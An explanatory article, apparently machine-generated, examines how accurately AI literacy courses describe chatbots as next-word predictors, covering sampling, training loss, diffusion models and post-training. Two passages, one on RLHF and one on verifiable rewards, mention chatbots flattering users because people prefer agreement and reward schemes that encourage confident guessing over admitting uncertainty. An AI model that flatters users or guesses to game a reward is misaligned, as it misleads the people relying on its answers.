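# How accurate is the next-word-predictor explanation of chatbots taught in AI literacy courses?

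## What does it mean to say that a chatbot predicts the next word?

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. The best-known examples, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, each run on a language model. This is a neural network (a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers) that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next piece of text. Courses that teach the public about AI commonly simplify this to say that a chatbot works by predicting the next word, using patterns in its training text. Many add that a chatbot therefore understands nothing, has no sense of what is true and cannot know when it is wrong. Whether any of that follows depends on which of three things people mean by "predicts the next word".

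### How a language model writes

The "word" in the phrase is a token, the unit of text that a model reads and writes. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives the example of "unbelievable", which splits into "un", "believ" and "able", while "apple" stays whole. Developers set the vocabulary, the full list of tokens, before training begins. DiffusionGemma, an experimental model from Google DeepMind, has a vocabulary of 262,000 tokens, according to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026).

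Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". The model returns one number for each token in the vocabulary, and the numbers add up to 1. The figures below are invented for illustration and treat each city's name as a single token.

| Next token | Probability | Probability at temperature 0.5 | Loss if the training text continues this way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.48 |
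| Sydney | 0.21 | 0.10 | 1.56 |
| a | 0.05 | 0.006 | 3.00 |
| located | 0.03 | 0.002 | 3.51 |
| Melbourne | 0.03 | 0.002 | 3.51 |
| all other tokens together | 0.06 | close to 0 | varies |

The network only produces the list of probabilities. A much simpler piece of software then picks one token from it. If that software always takes the top token, the reply is "Canberra" every time. Chatbots usually sample instead, drawing a token at random in proportion to its probability. With "Canberra" at 62% and "Sydney" at 21%, a hundred runs would produce "Sydney" about 21 times. The reason for sampling, according to Sanderson and Sun (2024) in *Large Language Models explained briefly*, is that text looks more natural when it sometimes includes less likely words. Sampling is also why the same question can get different answers on different days, although the network computes the same probabilities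 from the same input.

Developers can adjust how random the sampling is with a setting called temperature. The software raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 0.5 therefore squares every probability before rescaling, which increases the share of the most likely word. Sydney's share drops from 21% to about 10% without any change to the network. A single reply of "Sydney" does not show that the model ranks Sydney first, because a reply is only one sample from the distribution the model has learned. Lin (2026) emphasises this distinction in *Six misconceptions about large language models*.

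The software then adds the chosen token to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text. After "The capital of Australia is Canberra", a full stop might get a probability of 0.55 and a comma 0.30. This repeats until the software draws a special token that marks the end of the answer, so an answer of 300 tokens takes about 300 runs. If the software drew "Sydney" instead of "Canberra", the next run starts from "The capital of Australia is Sydney". The software doesn't go back to delete the mistake, though a later token can begin a correction.

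"Next" describes only where the new token goes, not how much text the network uses to work out the probabilities. A modern chatbot can process hundreds of pages before it produces one token.

### What pretraining rewards

The probabilities come out of training. In the first stage, pretraining, developers run the model over existing text and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, so that the token that actually comes next gets a higher probability. The measure of error is the loss:

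loss = −log(probability the model gave to the actual next token)

With natural logarithms, a model that gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.62 has a loss of 0.48 when the text does continue with "Canberra". The loss is 3.00 for a model that gave it 0.05, and 0.01 for one that gave it 0.99. Confident mistakes produce large losses because the loss grows without limit as the probability of the actual token approaches zero.

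Nobody has to label the training text, because the word that comes next in it is the correct answer, and every position in a passage is a separate exercise. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open models, describes pretraining on sequences of about 8,000 tokens drawn from web pages, code, mathematics, scientific writing and text in many languages. Some of the models were trained on about 22 trillion tokens. About 10 trillion tokens of the training mix were synthetic, meaning that machines had generated them.

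In pretraining, a model is trained to predict the text, whether or not the text is correct. Imagine that 80 out of 100 passages with this opening continue "Canberra" and 20 continue "Sydney", and that nothing earlier in the passages helps to tell them apart. A model that gives Canberra a probability of 0.8 and Sydney 0.2 has an average loss of 0.50. A model that gives them 0.99 and 0.01 is closer to the truth about Australia, but its average loss is higher, at 0.93. The loss is lowest when the probabilities match the frequencies in the text. In practice, earlier text often does help, because an encyclopedia entry and a careless forum post look different from their first lines. A model can then lower its loss by giving Canberra a higher probability in the encyclopedia entry than in the forum post.

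The arithmetic has another consequence, which the word "next" tends to hide. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one calculated from everything before it:

P(whole text) = P(token 1) × P(token 2, given token 1) × P(token 3, given tokens 1 and 2) × …

In the example, "Canberra" followed by a full stop has probability 0.62 × 0.55, or about 0.34. Because logarithms turn products into sums, the losses on the individual tokens add up to exactly minus the logarithm of the whole passage's probability. Training a model to predict each next token well is therefore the same task as training it to give high probability to whole documents. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) gives a mathematical argument that reducing the next-token loss leads to models that are statistically indistinguishable from the source of their training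 text. The result assumes an idealised training process, and real models fall short of it, but it counts against the idea that a next-token objective can only teach local word patterns.

A model that has only been through pretraining is called a base model. It continues text, so when given a question, it may write four more questions, as in an exam paper, instead of answering. Post-training is all the later training that turns a base model into a chatbot. It includes imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model writes whole answers and high scores make similar answers more likely. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) notes that these stages are usually invisible from the outside, which may be part of why people so often describe the finished chatbot as if it had only been pretrained.

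### Three claims in one phrase

"It predicts the next word" can be a claim about a chatbot's output, its training or its internal computation. As a claim about output, it means that the chatbot produces text one token at a time, which is true of nearly every chatbot, with some qualifications. As a claim about training, it means that the developers optimised the model to predict text, which is partly true. As a claim about computation, it means that predicting a word is all that happens between the question and the answer. Someone who knows only the phrase knows very little about that computation.

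### The output

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) argue in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* that calling language models next-word predictors understates what they are, but they accept it as a description of how the models produce text. They quote the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, who called it "an engineering fact". Today's products complicate this description, though.

Many chatbots now write a long stretch of reasoning before they answer, and users often see little or none of it. The DiffusionGemma report counts this among the hallmarks of current frontier systems, and Chen puts the length at thousands of tokens in *Mercury 2*, a post on the blog of the AI company Inception. The same loop produces these tokens, so the output claim still holds. But the reasoning now comes between the question and the visible answer. If it already contains "Sydney is the largest city, but parliament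 sits in Canberra", the probabilities after "The capital of Australia is" will be quite different from those in the table.

The next-word explanation leaves out more when a chatbot uses tools. To search the web, the model writes a search request token by token, then other software runs the search and adds the results, which the model did not predict, to the text for the next run. Lin describes this arrangement as a closed loop that can work as a decision-making controller even though each run of the model is still next-token prediction. So a learner who thinks a chatbot with search switched on completes sentences only from memory is mistaken.

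To save time without changing the probabilities, many systems have a small, fast model draft several tokens, typically eight, which the large model then checks together. According to the DiffusionGemma report, this yields three to six tokens per run of the large model, rather than one at a time.

Diffusion language models are an exception. They start with a block of random or blank tokens and revise the whole block over several passes until it becomes readable text, so a word near the end can appear before one near the beginning. DiffusionGemma uses blocks of 256 tokens and takes about 12 passes per block on average. In October 2026 Inception released a commercial diffusion model, Mercury 3, which produces more than 1,000 tokens a second. Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* reports that Mercury 3 outperforms GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 on a range of benchmarks. Both of those are small models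 that their makers built for speed, and stronger models are on the market.

Most language models still write in order. *Continuous diffusion language models* (Dieleman, 2026), a survey by a researcher at Google DeepMind, describes modern models as "by and large" generating one token at a time, and *Inception's Mercury 3* (Constantin, 2026) treats diffusion as a departure from the design behind most chatbots. One reason is that diffusion models need more computing power in pretraining to predict text as well as models that write in order. The usual figure was 16 times as much. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training about 1,700 models. It found 12.8 times for diffusion models that work on the full text at once and only 3 times for its best design with blocks of four tokens, so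 the gap shrinks as the model gets closer to writing left to right.

The two designs are also merging. Nearly all large diffusion models now write blocks of text in the ordinary order, and only the tokens within a block come out of sequence. Google DeepMind made DiffusionGemma by retraining an ordinary next-token model, with some loss of quality, and it can still write one token at a time. *Unlocking Lossless Speedups in LLMs via Discrete Diffusion* (Liu, 2026) keeps the standard next-token probabilities and uses diffusion only to draw several tokens from them at once. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model beat the 26-billion-parameter DiffusionGemma on every benchmark in the comparison. For now, "one token at a time" fairly describes most chatbots, but a course that presents it as part of the definition of a language model will be wrong about some products already on sale.

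### The training

The phrase "predicts the next word" describes pretraining almost literally. *Multi-Token Prediction Needs Registers* (2025) traces this objective to the mathematician Claude Shannon's work of 1948 and 1951 and describes it as still the core objective for models that generate text in order. Some developers also train their models to predict several tokens ahead. The phrase describes post-training less well, because reinforcement learning scores whole answers, with no actual next token to check each prediction against.

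The verb "predict" also changes its meaning between training and use. During pretraining, the model predicts the next token in an existing document, so its prediction can be better or worse compared with the actual token. When somebody asks a chatbot for a poem, the model uses the same mechanism to write new text, with no existing poem to match.

Grzankowski and colleagues base an argument on this change of role. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its makers started refining it for play, with colours and moulds. WD-40 was made to displace water. Many people use it as a lubricant, but there is little evidence that its makers ever changed it to lubricate better, so Grzankowski and colleagues still consider it just a water displacer. Language models are like Play-Doh, because developers go on to optimise them for answering questions and giving advice. This is a reasonable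 case for calling a chatbot more than a predictor, but it establishes only what the chatbot is for, not how well it answers questions or gives advice.

### The computation inside

The phrase "predicts the next word" describes what goes into the network and what comes out. In between, as Sanderson and Sun explain, the network turns each token into a long list of numbers. Each layer then passes information between the lists, so the numbers for "bank" change if "river" is nearby. After the final layer, the network converts the last list into probabilities for the next token. Researchers designed this framework, but nobody chose the values of its hundreds of billions of parameters, which is why it is hard to tell why a model makes a particular prediction.

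Very different mechanisms could produce the table for "The capital of Australia is", and all of them would be predicting the next word. One program might count how often each word followed that exact phrase. Another might look up Australia in a stored list of countries and capitals. A third might work from a detailed model of geography and of the mistakes people make about it.

A chatbot can't predict the next word only by counting which words followed which in its training text, which is the mechanism that "autocomplete" brings to mind. With a vocabulary of 262,000 tokens, there are more than 10^54 possible sequences of ten tokens, more than the number of atoms in the Earth. Most are gibberish, but there are still far more sensible ones than any training set could contain, and chatbots handle new sentences all the time. A model must therefore compute its probabilities from something more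 general than a record of past phrases. The arithmetic doesn't show what that is. It could be a patchwork of shallow rules or something that deserves to be called understanding.

Grzankowski and colleagues make the same point with two imaginary chatbots, one trained to answer questions about baseball and the other to give baking advice. The first can list the pitchers who threw no-hitters in the 1970s but is not much use on how to whisk an egg. Next-token prediction can't explain why, because both chatbots do it. The explanation has to come from what each model has learned, and finding that out requires experiments on the models themselves.

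## What do AI literacy courses teach about how chatbots work, and why?

AI literacy courses have to explain chatbots quickly, often to people who have never heard of a neural network, and many start with next-word prediction. Some use it only to advise learners to check a chatbot's answers, while others also make much stronger claims about what chatbots lack.

### The courses

The courses described here were selected from those whose wording is publicly available. They are not a representative sample, so they can show that learners encounter a particular claim, but not how often.

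Oak National Academy's *Chatbot applications and other LLMs* (2025) is a lesson on large language models (LLMs) for Year 10 pupils in England, who are 14 or 15. Oak is a publicly funded body that provides free lessons to schools. The Department for Education's *The safe and effective use of AI in education* (2026) is a video series that trains school and college staff in England. Its transcripts date from May 2026.

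*Modern-day oracles or bullshit machines?* (Bergstrom and West, 2025) is a free online course for students and the general public by two professors at the University of Washington. Its lessons take five to ten minutes each and cover what chatbots are, how they work and when they are likely to mislead people. *Large language models (LLMs) (11-14)* is part of Experience AI, a set of school lessons that the Raspberry Pi Foundation, a British computing charity, developed with the AI laboratory Google DeepMind.

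The American non-profit Code.org renamed itself CodeAI in June 2026. CodeAI's *New Data* (2026) puts its reach at more than 150 million students in 190 countries, and GeekWire's *Solidifying its shift to AI education, Code.org rebrands as CodeAI* gives a figure of 33 million for its Hour of AI, a yearly event built around one-hour activities. Those totals include lessons that aren't about chatbots. Two pieces of its material are relevant here, the video *Chatbots and Large Language Models Part 2* and the lesson plan *Interacting with Language Models*. According to DCMP's *How Chatbots and Language Models Work*, two AI industry executives host the full seven-minute version of the video. They are Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, and Cristobal Valenzuela, chief executive of Runway.

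Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, developed its AI Fluency course with the academics Rick Dakan and Joseph Feller. The course's lesson *What is Generative AI?* explains how the models work.

| Course | Post-training | Advice to learners |
|---|---|---|
| Oak National Academy | The lesson page mentions only training on text | Look for bias and don't assume the output is trustworthy |
| Department for Education | Absent from the two modules on how AI works and how to use it | Check every output against trusted sources, and have a specialist review expert material |
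| Bergstrom and West | Explained, with flattery as a side effect | Use chatbots for ideas and questions, but don't trust their answers |
| Raspberry Pi Foundation and Google DeepMind | The published outline has a part on data but none on post-training | Judge which situations suit a language model |
| Code.org | The video mentions "human tuning" | Keep a record of hallucinations, and lower the temperature when accuracy matters |
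| Anthropic | Explained as "fine-tuning" | Divide the work, with people supplying judgement and oversight |

The courses agree far more on their advice than on the reasons for it. Those reasons contain five separate claims about chatbots, and evidence against one may not weaken the others.

### "It is only trained to predict text"

Several of these courses describe no training other than text prediction, so learners could easily conclude that developers train chatbots only to predict text, although none of the courses states this outright. Oak National Academy teaches that language models learn from large amounts of text and that their aim is "realistic conversations by predicting the next word or phrase". A quiz at the end asks for the main aim of a chatbot and counts "to solve maths problems" and "to translate languages" as wrong answers.

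The Department for Education tells staff that an AI tool is "only making predictions about what to output" from its training data. One of its videos uses "fine-tune" to mean sending the chatbot another prompt, though in AI research the word refers to post-training. The presenter compares this to marking an email as "not spam", which can retrain a spam filter. But a follow-up prompt adds to the text the model works from and doesn't change its parameters.

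Code.org's video first describes a computer that looks at a single letter to choose the next one, and later a neural network, trained on Shakespeare's plays, that uses everything written so far. The presenters then list three things that ChatGPT adds: training text from across the internet, tokens in place of letters, and "a lot of human tuning" to make its answers reasonable and safe. Even after this tuning, they say, the system is "still just using random probabilities to choose words". That wording is muddled, because the software does draw tokens at random, but the probabilities come from training, and tuning changes them.

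Bergstrom and West, in *Autocomplete in Overdrive*, explicitly reject the claim that chatbots are merely text prediction systems, arguing that such systems couldn't simulate conversation so effectively. They describe reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give the kinds of answers that people prefer. They use it to explain why chatbots tend to flatter people, which next-word prediction doesn't obviously account for. People enjoy praise and agreement, so a model trained on their preferences tends to provide both. Yet the same lesson later describes a chatbot as guessing which words would have come next if the user's question had been in its training data. That is a fair account of a base model, but not of a chatbot trained with RLHF.

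Post-training is simple enough to teach beginners. Anthropic covers both pretraining and fine-tuning in a lesson of 10 to 15 minutes. The accompanying video, *Generative AI fundamentals*, adds that fine-tuning often involves human feedback and reinforcement learning. *Pre-training and Fine-tuning*, part of an online computer science course from Aalto University in Finland, also introduces reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), along with instruction tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. It presents both methods as essential to widely used conversational assistants.

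Simplifying can also introduce errors. The Raspberry Pi Foundation's *The effects of anthropomorphisation on students' mental models of AI* suggests that teachers tell pupils a language model breaks up the prompt and "compares it to a vast dataset of text". That is closer to how a search engine works. The training text shaped the model's parameters, but the finished model doesn't look through that text to answer a question. Runestone Academy's *Spotting hallucinations*, a chapter of an online textbook, identifies the belief that AI looks up stored information as a misconception and says it leads people to mistake fluent text for accurate text.

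### "It does not plan, reason or understand"

Several courses begin with a modest version of this claim and end with a much stronger one. Oak lists as a misconception the idea that language models understand what they're saying "like a human does", and corrects it by saying that they "do not understand language or meaning". The Department for Education tells staff that AI "isn't able to think or understand things in the way that humans do", and then that it "doesn't really understand any of it". Bergstrom and West write that language models "don't reason the way that people do", and end the lesson by warning learners not to think that the models are "capable of logical reasoning". In the course's *Video transcripts*, Bergstrom goes further, saying of a chatbot, "It doesn't understand anything."

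The modest version is easy to accept. Language models have no bodies, and some learned from trillions of tokens, more than a person could read in a lifetime. But a system can reason differently from people and still reason. Oak and the Department for Education support the stronger version only by pointing out that the model predicts its output from patterns in data. Bergstrom and West give more support for it in *The Nature of Bullshit*, where they write that these systems have no underlying model of physics and no rules of logic, and that their words don't refer to things in the world. At least the first two claims are about what happens inside the network, so researchers can look for evidence for or against them.

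The government training isn't consistent on this point. Its first module defines large language models as "designed to understand and generate human-like texts" and explains that they analyse a prompt "for context and meaning". In the second, an invited speaker from Common Sense Media, an American organisation that advises families and schools on technology, tells staff that there is no real consciousness behind the output. In her next sentence she says that the system "thinks it's creating what it thinks you want", which suggests that even people trying to avoid the language of thought find it hard to explain a chatbot without it.

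Other teaching material starts from the same facts about prediction but concludes that models do understand. The description of a short classroom video, GBH's *How large language models like ChatGPT work*, says that models guess the next word from patterns, but that to do this well "the AI also has to understand the sentence". Anthropic's video says pretraining gives models a "broad and nuanced understanding of both language and concepts", and lists step-by-step reasoning among the abilities that emerged as models grew. Anthropic sells a chatbot and benefits when people think well of it, though its written lesson also lists complex reasoning among the current limitations. Neither source gives learners more evidence that models understand than Oak gives that they don't.

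AI literacy courses say less about whether chatbots plan than about whether they understand, but they still raise the question of planning when they compare chatbots to autocomplete. A phone suggests the next word of a message without planning how the message will end, so someone who hears that a chatbot is a more powerful version of this may reasonably assume that it doesn't plan either.

### "It has no sense of truth"

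The courses differ more clearly on this point. Bergstrom and West write that language models "don't even have a fundamental sense of truth and falsehood". They call the resulting text bullshit, a term they take from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished it from lying. A liar knows the truth and tries to lead people away from it, while a bullshitter wants to persuade and either doesn't know the truth or doesn't care about it. On this account chatbots can't lie because, as Bergstrom and West write, "they don't know the truth".

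"Doesn't know" and "doesn't care" are different claims, however, and either fits the definition. Saying that a model doesn't know the truth implies that its internal numbers carry no information about which statements are true, while saying that it doesn't care implies only that such information, if it exists, doesn't control what the model writes. If a model carried the information and still wrote falsehoods, the first claim would be wrong and the second might be right. The philosopher Michael Townsen Hicks, who has also argued for the word "bullshit", chose the second version in an email quoted in Fast Company's *Why experts are using the word 'bullshit' to describe AI's flaws*. He wrote that chatbots produce bullshit in the sense that "they don't care about the truth of their ...".

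Oak and the Department for Education make weaker statements, and neither claims that a model cannot separate true statements from false ones. Oak teaches that nobody can guarantee that the training data is accurate, unbiased and trustworthy, which is a point about the text, not the model. The Department for Education tells staff that an AI system "simply doesn't know enough about the world" and "isn't grounded in the world we live in". The first phrase suggests that the model knows something.

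### "It cannot tell when it is wrong"

This claim is about the model's own answers, while the previous one is about statements in general. A person can know many facts and still judge poorly which of their guesses are right.

Runestone Academy makes the claim most directly, saying that language models "lack built-in mechanisms to distinguish between learned patterns and plausible fabrications" and so give inaccurate information confidently. Bergstrom and West come close when they say a model does what its makers designed it to do, which is to guess "and sound confident while doing it".

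Much of the material makes a more limited observation, that false answers often sound as sure as true ones. *Schools are starting to teach AI literacy* (Gecker and Bynum, 2026), an Associated Press report from August 2026, describes a course for pupils in Charleston, South Carolina. The course uses familiar situations, such as asking for help with a research paper, to show that a chatbot may invent studies and present them with complete authority. This gives people a good reason not to rely on tone when judging an answer, but it doesn't show whether the model had some internal sign that the answer was doubtful and failed to express it. The remedy depends on whether it did, because a developer can train a model to report doubt only if such a sign exists.

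### "This is why it makes things up"

The main practical reason for teaching how chatbots work is that they hallucinate, meaning they present false statements as fact. The courses give at least two explanations for this.

One explanation for chatbots' mistakes is flawed training data. Oak points to errors and bias in the training text. The Department for Education tells staff that models predict from patterns in their data, so their accuracy often depends on how good and complete the data is. It says another cause is gaps in real-world understanding, which the system fills incorrectly. Its example of an easily spotted hallucination is the suggestion that glue will stop cheese sliding off a pizza.

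The other explanation is that making things up is part of the design. Bergstrom and West object to the word "hallucination" because it suggests a malfunction, and they think a machine built to produce plausible text is working as designed when it produces a plausible falsehood. *Is using AI for school work cheating?*, a vocabulary unit for American schools, also attributes hallucinations to what designers built the models to do.

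If errors in the training text were the only cause of hallucinations, developers could stop them by cleaning the text. But if the training objective causes them, a model trained only on true sentences would still invent answers to questions those sentences didn't cover. Both explanations could be partly right. Even so, a learner who has heard only about bad data may expect too much from a chatbot trained on trusted material.

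Code.org takes a more practical approach. In its lesson plan, the teacher tells pupils that "hallucinations will happen", and pupils look for them, try different temperature settings and may keep a chart of what they find. The lesson teaches that low temperatures suit tasks that need accuracy, but the plan also notes that changing the temperature makes only a small difference to hallucinations in its scenarios. This is because a low temperature favours whichever token the model already ranks first, so if that token is wrong, the chatbot will be wrong almost every time.

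### What the official frameworks ask for

Governments have begun to set out what people should know about AI. On 18 June 2026, the European Commission and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched the final version of an AI literacy framework for primary and secondary schools. According to the Commission's *New AI Literacy Framework helps schools prepare learners*, the framework has four domains and 19 competences, and should address problems that include misconceptions about AI. CodeAI supported the work, and more than 2,000 people from over 100 countries commented on the draft (Rowe, 2026, *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*).

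The AILit Framework includes a knowledge item that begins "AI is not human" and explains that AI systems combine step-by-step procedures with statistical inference. This item describes AI in general, not only chatbots, and a teacher can accept it without believing that a language model understands nothing. A separate item warns that advanced generated content can make it hard for people to tell fact from fabrication, but leaves open whether the model can tell them apart.

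The U.S. Department of Labor (2026) issued a voluntary framework for workers and training providers on 13 February. The department writes that workers don't need technical mastery but do need the right vocabulary and mental models. One example of what to teach is that AI systems generate responses from statistical patterns, and so can respond differently to the same input. The framework also distinguishes training, which builds the model from large datasets, from inference, which uses the finished model. This passage doesn't divide training into further stages. The department warns of "confident but incorrect outputs" and advises workers to verify results and avoid overreliance. It also asks them to understand that every AI system reflects human decisions about data, goals and parameters.

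A course could meet the official requirements quoted here without teaching any of the five claims in its strong form. Lesson writers added the statements that a chatbot understands nothing or has no sense of truth.

### Where the explanation came from

Next-word prediction is much older than chatbots. A teacher's online lesson, *Build a Next-Word Robot*, traces the idea to the Russian mathematician Andrey Markov, who studied how one item in a sequence helps to predict the next, and to Claude Shannon's work of 1948. Shannon produced imitation English by choosing letters, and then words, according to how often they followed one another. The results looked more like English as he used more of the preceding text. Code.org's video has a similar progression from single letters to longer stretches of context.

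Shannon's 1951 paper *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* describes a version with a human predictor. A person tried to guess a hidden passage one letter at a time and learned the correct letter after each mistake. In one example, the first guess was right for 89 of 129 letters, or 69%. Shannon wanted to measure how predictable English is, and the method worked because a fluent speaker uses a lot of knowledge to make each guess, including grammar, common phrases and the subject of the passage.

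Bergstrom and West open their course with nearly the same game. They ask readers where a horse and a cow went home to after eating grass, and note that both people and ChatGPT tend to answer "barn". A reader probably uses knowledge of farms to answer. The exercise shows that a person and a program can make the same prediction, but on its own it gives no evidence about whether the program also uses knowledge of farms.

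The comparison with autocomplete explains next-word prediction through something most people have on their phones. The Raspberry Pi Foundation's *How anthropomorphism hinders AI education*, which explains the thinking behind the Experience AI lessons, says that a language model predicts the likely order of words "a bit like the autocomplete function of a smartphone". Bergstrom and West call language models vastly more powerful than a phone's autocomplete but similar in principle. Some teachers limit the comparison. According to the background notes to *Language models*, a pencil-and-paper activity, large language models use much more context than autocorrect does.

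The argument that prediction involves no meaning became widely known through *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. "Stochastic" means governed by chance. The paper describes a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how those forms combine, "without any reference to meaning". It appeared more than a year before ChatGPT, when the best-known large models, such as GPT-3, were base models, so its description of how models work predates the chatbots that courses now apply it to. Its argument about meaning doesn't depend on that difference. Bender and her colleagues held that a system can't get access to meaning from text alone, without any link to the world or to a speaker's intentions. More training wouldn't answer that objection unless it supplied such a link.

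### Why educators use it

The explanation fits into the time schools have. CodeAI reports that 84% of American students use AI, but only 16% of high school leaders say all their students learn about it in school, so one lesson may be all that many students get. *Large Language Models: Math, not Magic*, an Hour of AI activity from Hello World, fills one class period and needs no coding experience, no accounts and no preparation beyond reading the plan. Teachers can also begin with next-word prediction without misleading students. *The surprising power of next word prediction*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls pretraining "a good place to start" but cautions that the full story is more complex.

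Pupils can also act out next-word prediction, which is harder to do with a neural network. Fasiang and Long's *Large Language MadLibs* describes a two-day sequence for high schools that doesn't need a computer. On the first day, pupils act as a language model with only one list of word probabilities, rolling dice to fill the blanks in a story without looking at the surrounding words. On the second day, the probabilities depend on context, and pupils see that context improves the story but can also introduce bias. Bootstrap has a class survey its members on what comes next in a sentence and then work with the resulting probabilities. In Lane's classroom projects, pupils build a toy language model and find that longer chains of preceding words give more coherent text.

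These activities teach the output loop well. Pupils who have rolled the dice know from experience why a chatbot can answer the same question in different ways. It is harder to show where a large model's probabilities come from, because pupils are either given the probabilities or work them out by counting phrases, which is not how a large model works. The activities also leave out post-training, although a class could act out a simple version by scoring whole answers and making the high-scoring ones more likely.

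The reason educators argue for at greatest length is anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human qualities to things that aren't human. In the government training, Jane Waite, a computing education researcher at the University of Cambridge and the Raspberry Pi Foundation, says there is very strong evidence that students develop incorrect mental models when adults describe AI as if it were a person. Students may assume that AI has agency and must therefore be a good or evil character, and they may overestimate or underestimate what it can do. Waite is most concerned that students form relationships with the technology, which can lead to unintended influence or deliberate manipulation, especially of vulnerable students.

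Bergstrom gives a more personal reason. He avoids words such as "thinking" partly to remind himself that a chatbot is not an intelligent human being. In the course's video, he explains that for the first 51 years of his life, anything that could hold a conversation with him was one. He still forgets "over and over and over again" that a chatbot is different, and when people forget this, they assume that it has knowledge and abilities that it lacks.

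The Raspberry Pi Foundation turns these worries into rules about wording. It advises teachers to say that a speaker "processes" a voice instead of "listens", and that a model "generates" text instead of "creates" it. They should also name the people involved, so that "AI learns" becomes "AI developers build applications that…". The Foundation acknowledges the counterargument that human-like descriptions help younger children understand complicated things in science, but says the risk depends on how close the thing described is to real intelligence. Nobody is likely to believe that the tide literally wants to come in, but a child may well believe that a monkey or a chatbot wants things.

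These are good reasons to teach that a chatbot isn't a person, but weaker reasons to teach that it understands nothing. A pupil can learn that a chatbot has no feelings, can't offer friendship and isn't responsible for its answers without taking a view on whether it can reason. Replacing "understands" with "processes" is sensibly cautious when the facts are uncertain, but it isn't evidence about whether chatbots understand. It may also hide a difference that matters to users, since calculators, spam filters and chatbots all process their input.

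Waite's argument about responsibility gives educators a reason to say more about training. She warns that people who treat a chatbot as a character will hold it responsible instead of the people who designed and developed it. During post-training, developers make many of the decisions that users notice, such as which requests the chatbot refuses and how readily it agrees with users. A pupil who learns only that the chatbot predicts words from internet text is more likely to blame the internet for the results of those decisions. Everyday AI's 45-minute lesson *Intro to LLMs* covers some of the developers' role by teaching that biased output can come from their directives as well as from patterns in the data.

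## Is a chatbot still a next-word predictor after post-training?

Post-training, which several of the courses leave out, is only partly text prediction. A model learning to imitate example answers still predicts the next token of existing text, but in reinforcement learning there is no existing text to predict. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives models new abilities or mostly brings out abilities they gained from predicting text.

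### Imitating example answers

In *LLMs Do Not Predict the Next Word*, Dalvi (2025) gives the example of asking the base model GPT-3 to "Write an article about American football". The model might continue the sentence with "and its influence on television in America" instead of writing the article.

Developers correct this by training the model on a collection of requests with good answers. The loss is the same as in pretraining, except that it counts only the tokens of the answer, although the model also reads the request. PyTorch, the project behind a widely used neural network library, explains that the request is left out of the loss because the model should learn to answer requests rather than write them.

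Imitation is therefore next-token prediction on chosen text. If the example article begins "American football is a game for two teams", the model gets a low loss only by giving those words a high probability. Favoring an equally good article with a different opening does not lower the loss. The chosen text can be tiny compared with the pretraining text. Dalvi cites FLAN, an early model of this kind, which was pretrained on 2.49 trillion tokens and then learned from about 250 million tokens of instructions and answers, roughly one ten-thousandth as many.

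PyTorch compares imitation to learning chess by copying Magnus Carlsen's moves. A perfect student would play as well as Carlsen but could not get better than him. Reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit, because a score can reward an answer better than any example.

### Learning from human preferences

In RLHF, the score comes from a model of which answers people prefer. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI began with imitation, using about 13,000 prompts. For about 33,000 prompts, hired contractors then ranked different answers that the models had written. The researchers used these rankings to train a reward model, a separate network that reads a prompt with a complete answer and returns a single number. Dalvi gives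 its loss in simplified form:

loss = −log σ(score of the preferred answer − score of the other answer)

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If the preferred answer scores 2.0 and the other 0.5, the difference is 1.5, σ gives 0.82 and the loss is 0.20. If the reward model swaps the two scores, the loss is 1.70.

In the last step, the language model wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely. These prompts came without example answers, so there was no actual next token to compare with the language model's probabilities. The reward model predicts people's preferences, not text.

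This stage still included some next-token prediction. RLHF made the model worse at some standard language tests, so the researchers mixed pretraining updates back in. As Dalvi explains, the full objective has three parts: the reward, a penalty for moving far from the starting model, and next-token prediction on pretraining text. Only the last directly trains the model to predict text, though the penalty arguably does so indirectly by keeping the model close to one that learned from text.

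Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks where the prompt supplied all the facts, such as summarising a document, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. These comparisons cover imitation and RLHF together, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning alone.

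### Learning from answers that a program can check

In mathematics and programming, software can often check whether an answer is right, so developers can use these verifiable rewards without a reward model. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports an unusually clean test of this approach. The company trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to a base model without an imitation stage first.

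For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. A simple program gave credit for a correct final answer and for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required layout. Nothing scored the reasoning itself. The algorithm then compared each answer with the rest of its group:

advantage = (score − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

If all 16 answers have the right layout and four are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. If all 16 have the right layout but are wrong, they all get the same score and the model learns nothing from that question. A scheme like this can also encourage guessing, because a wrong answer scores no lower than "I don't know".

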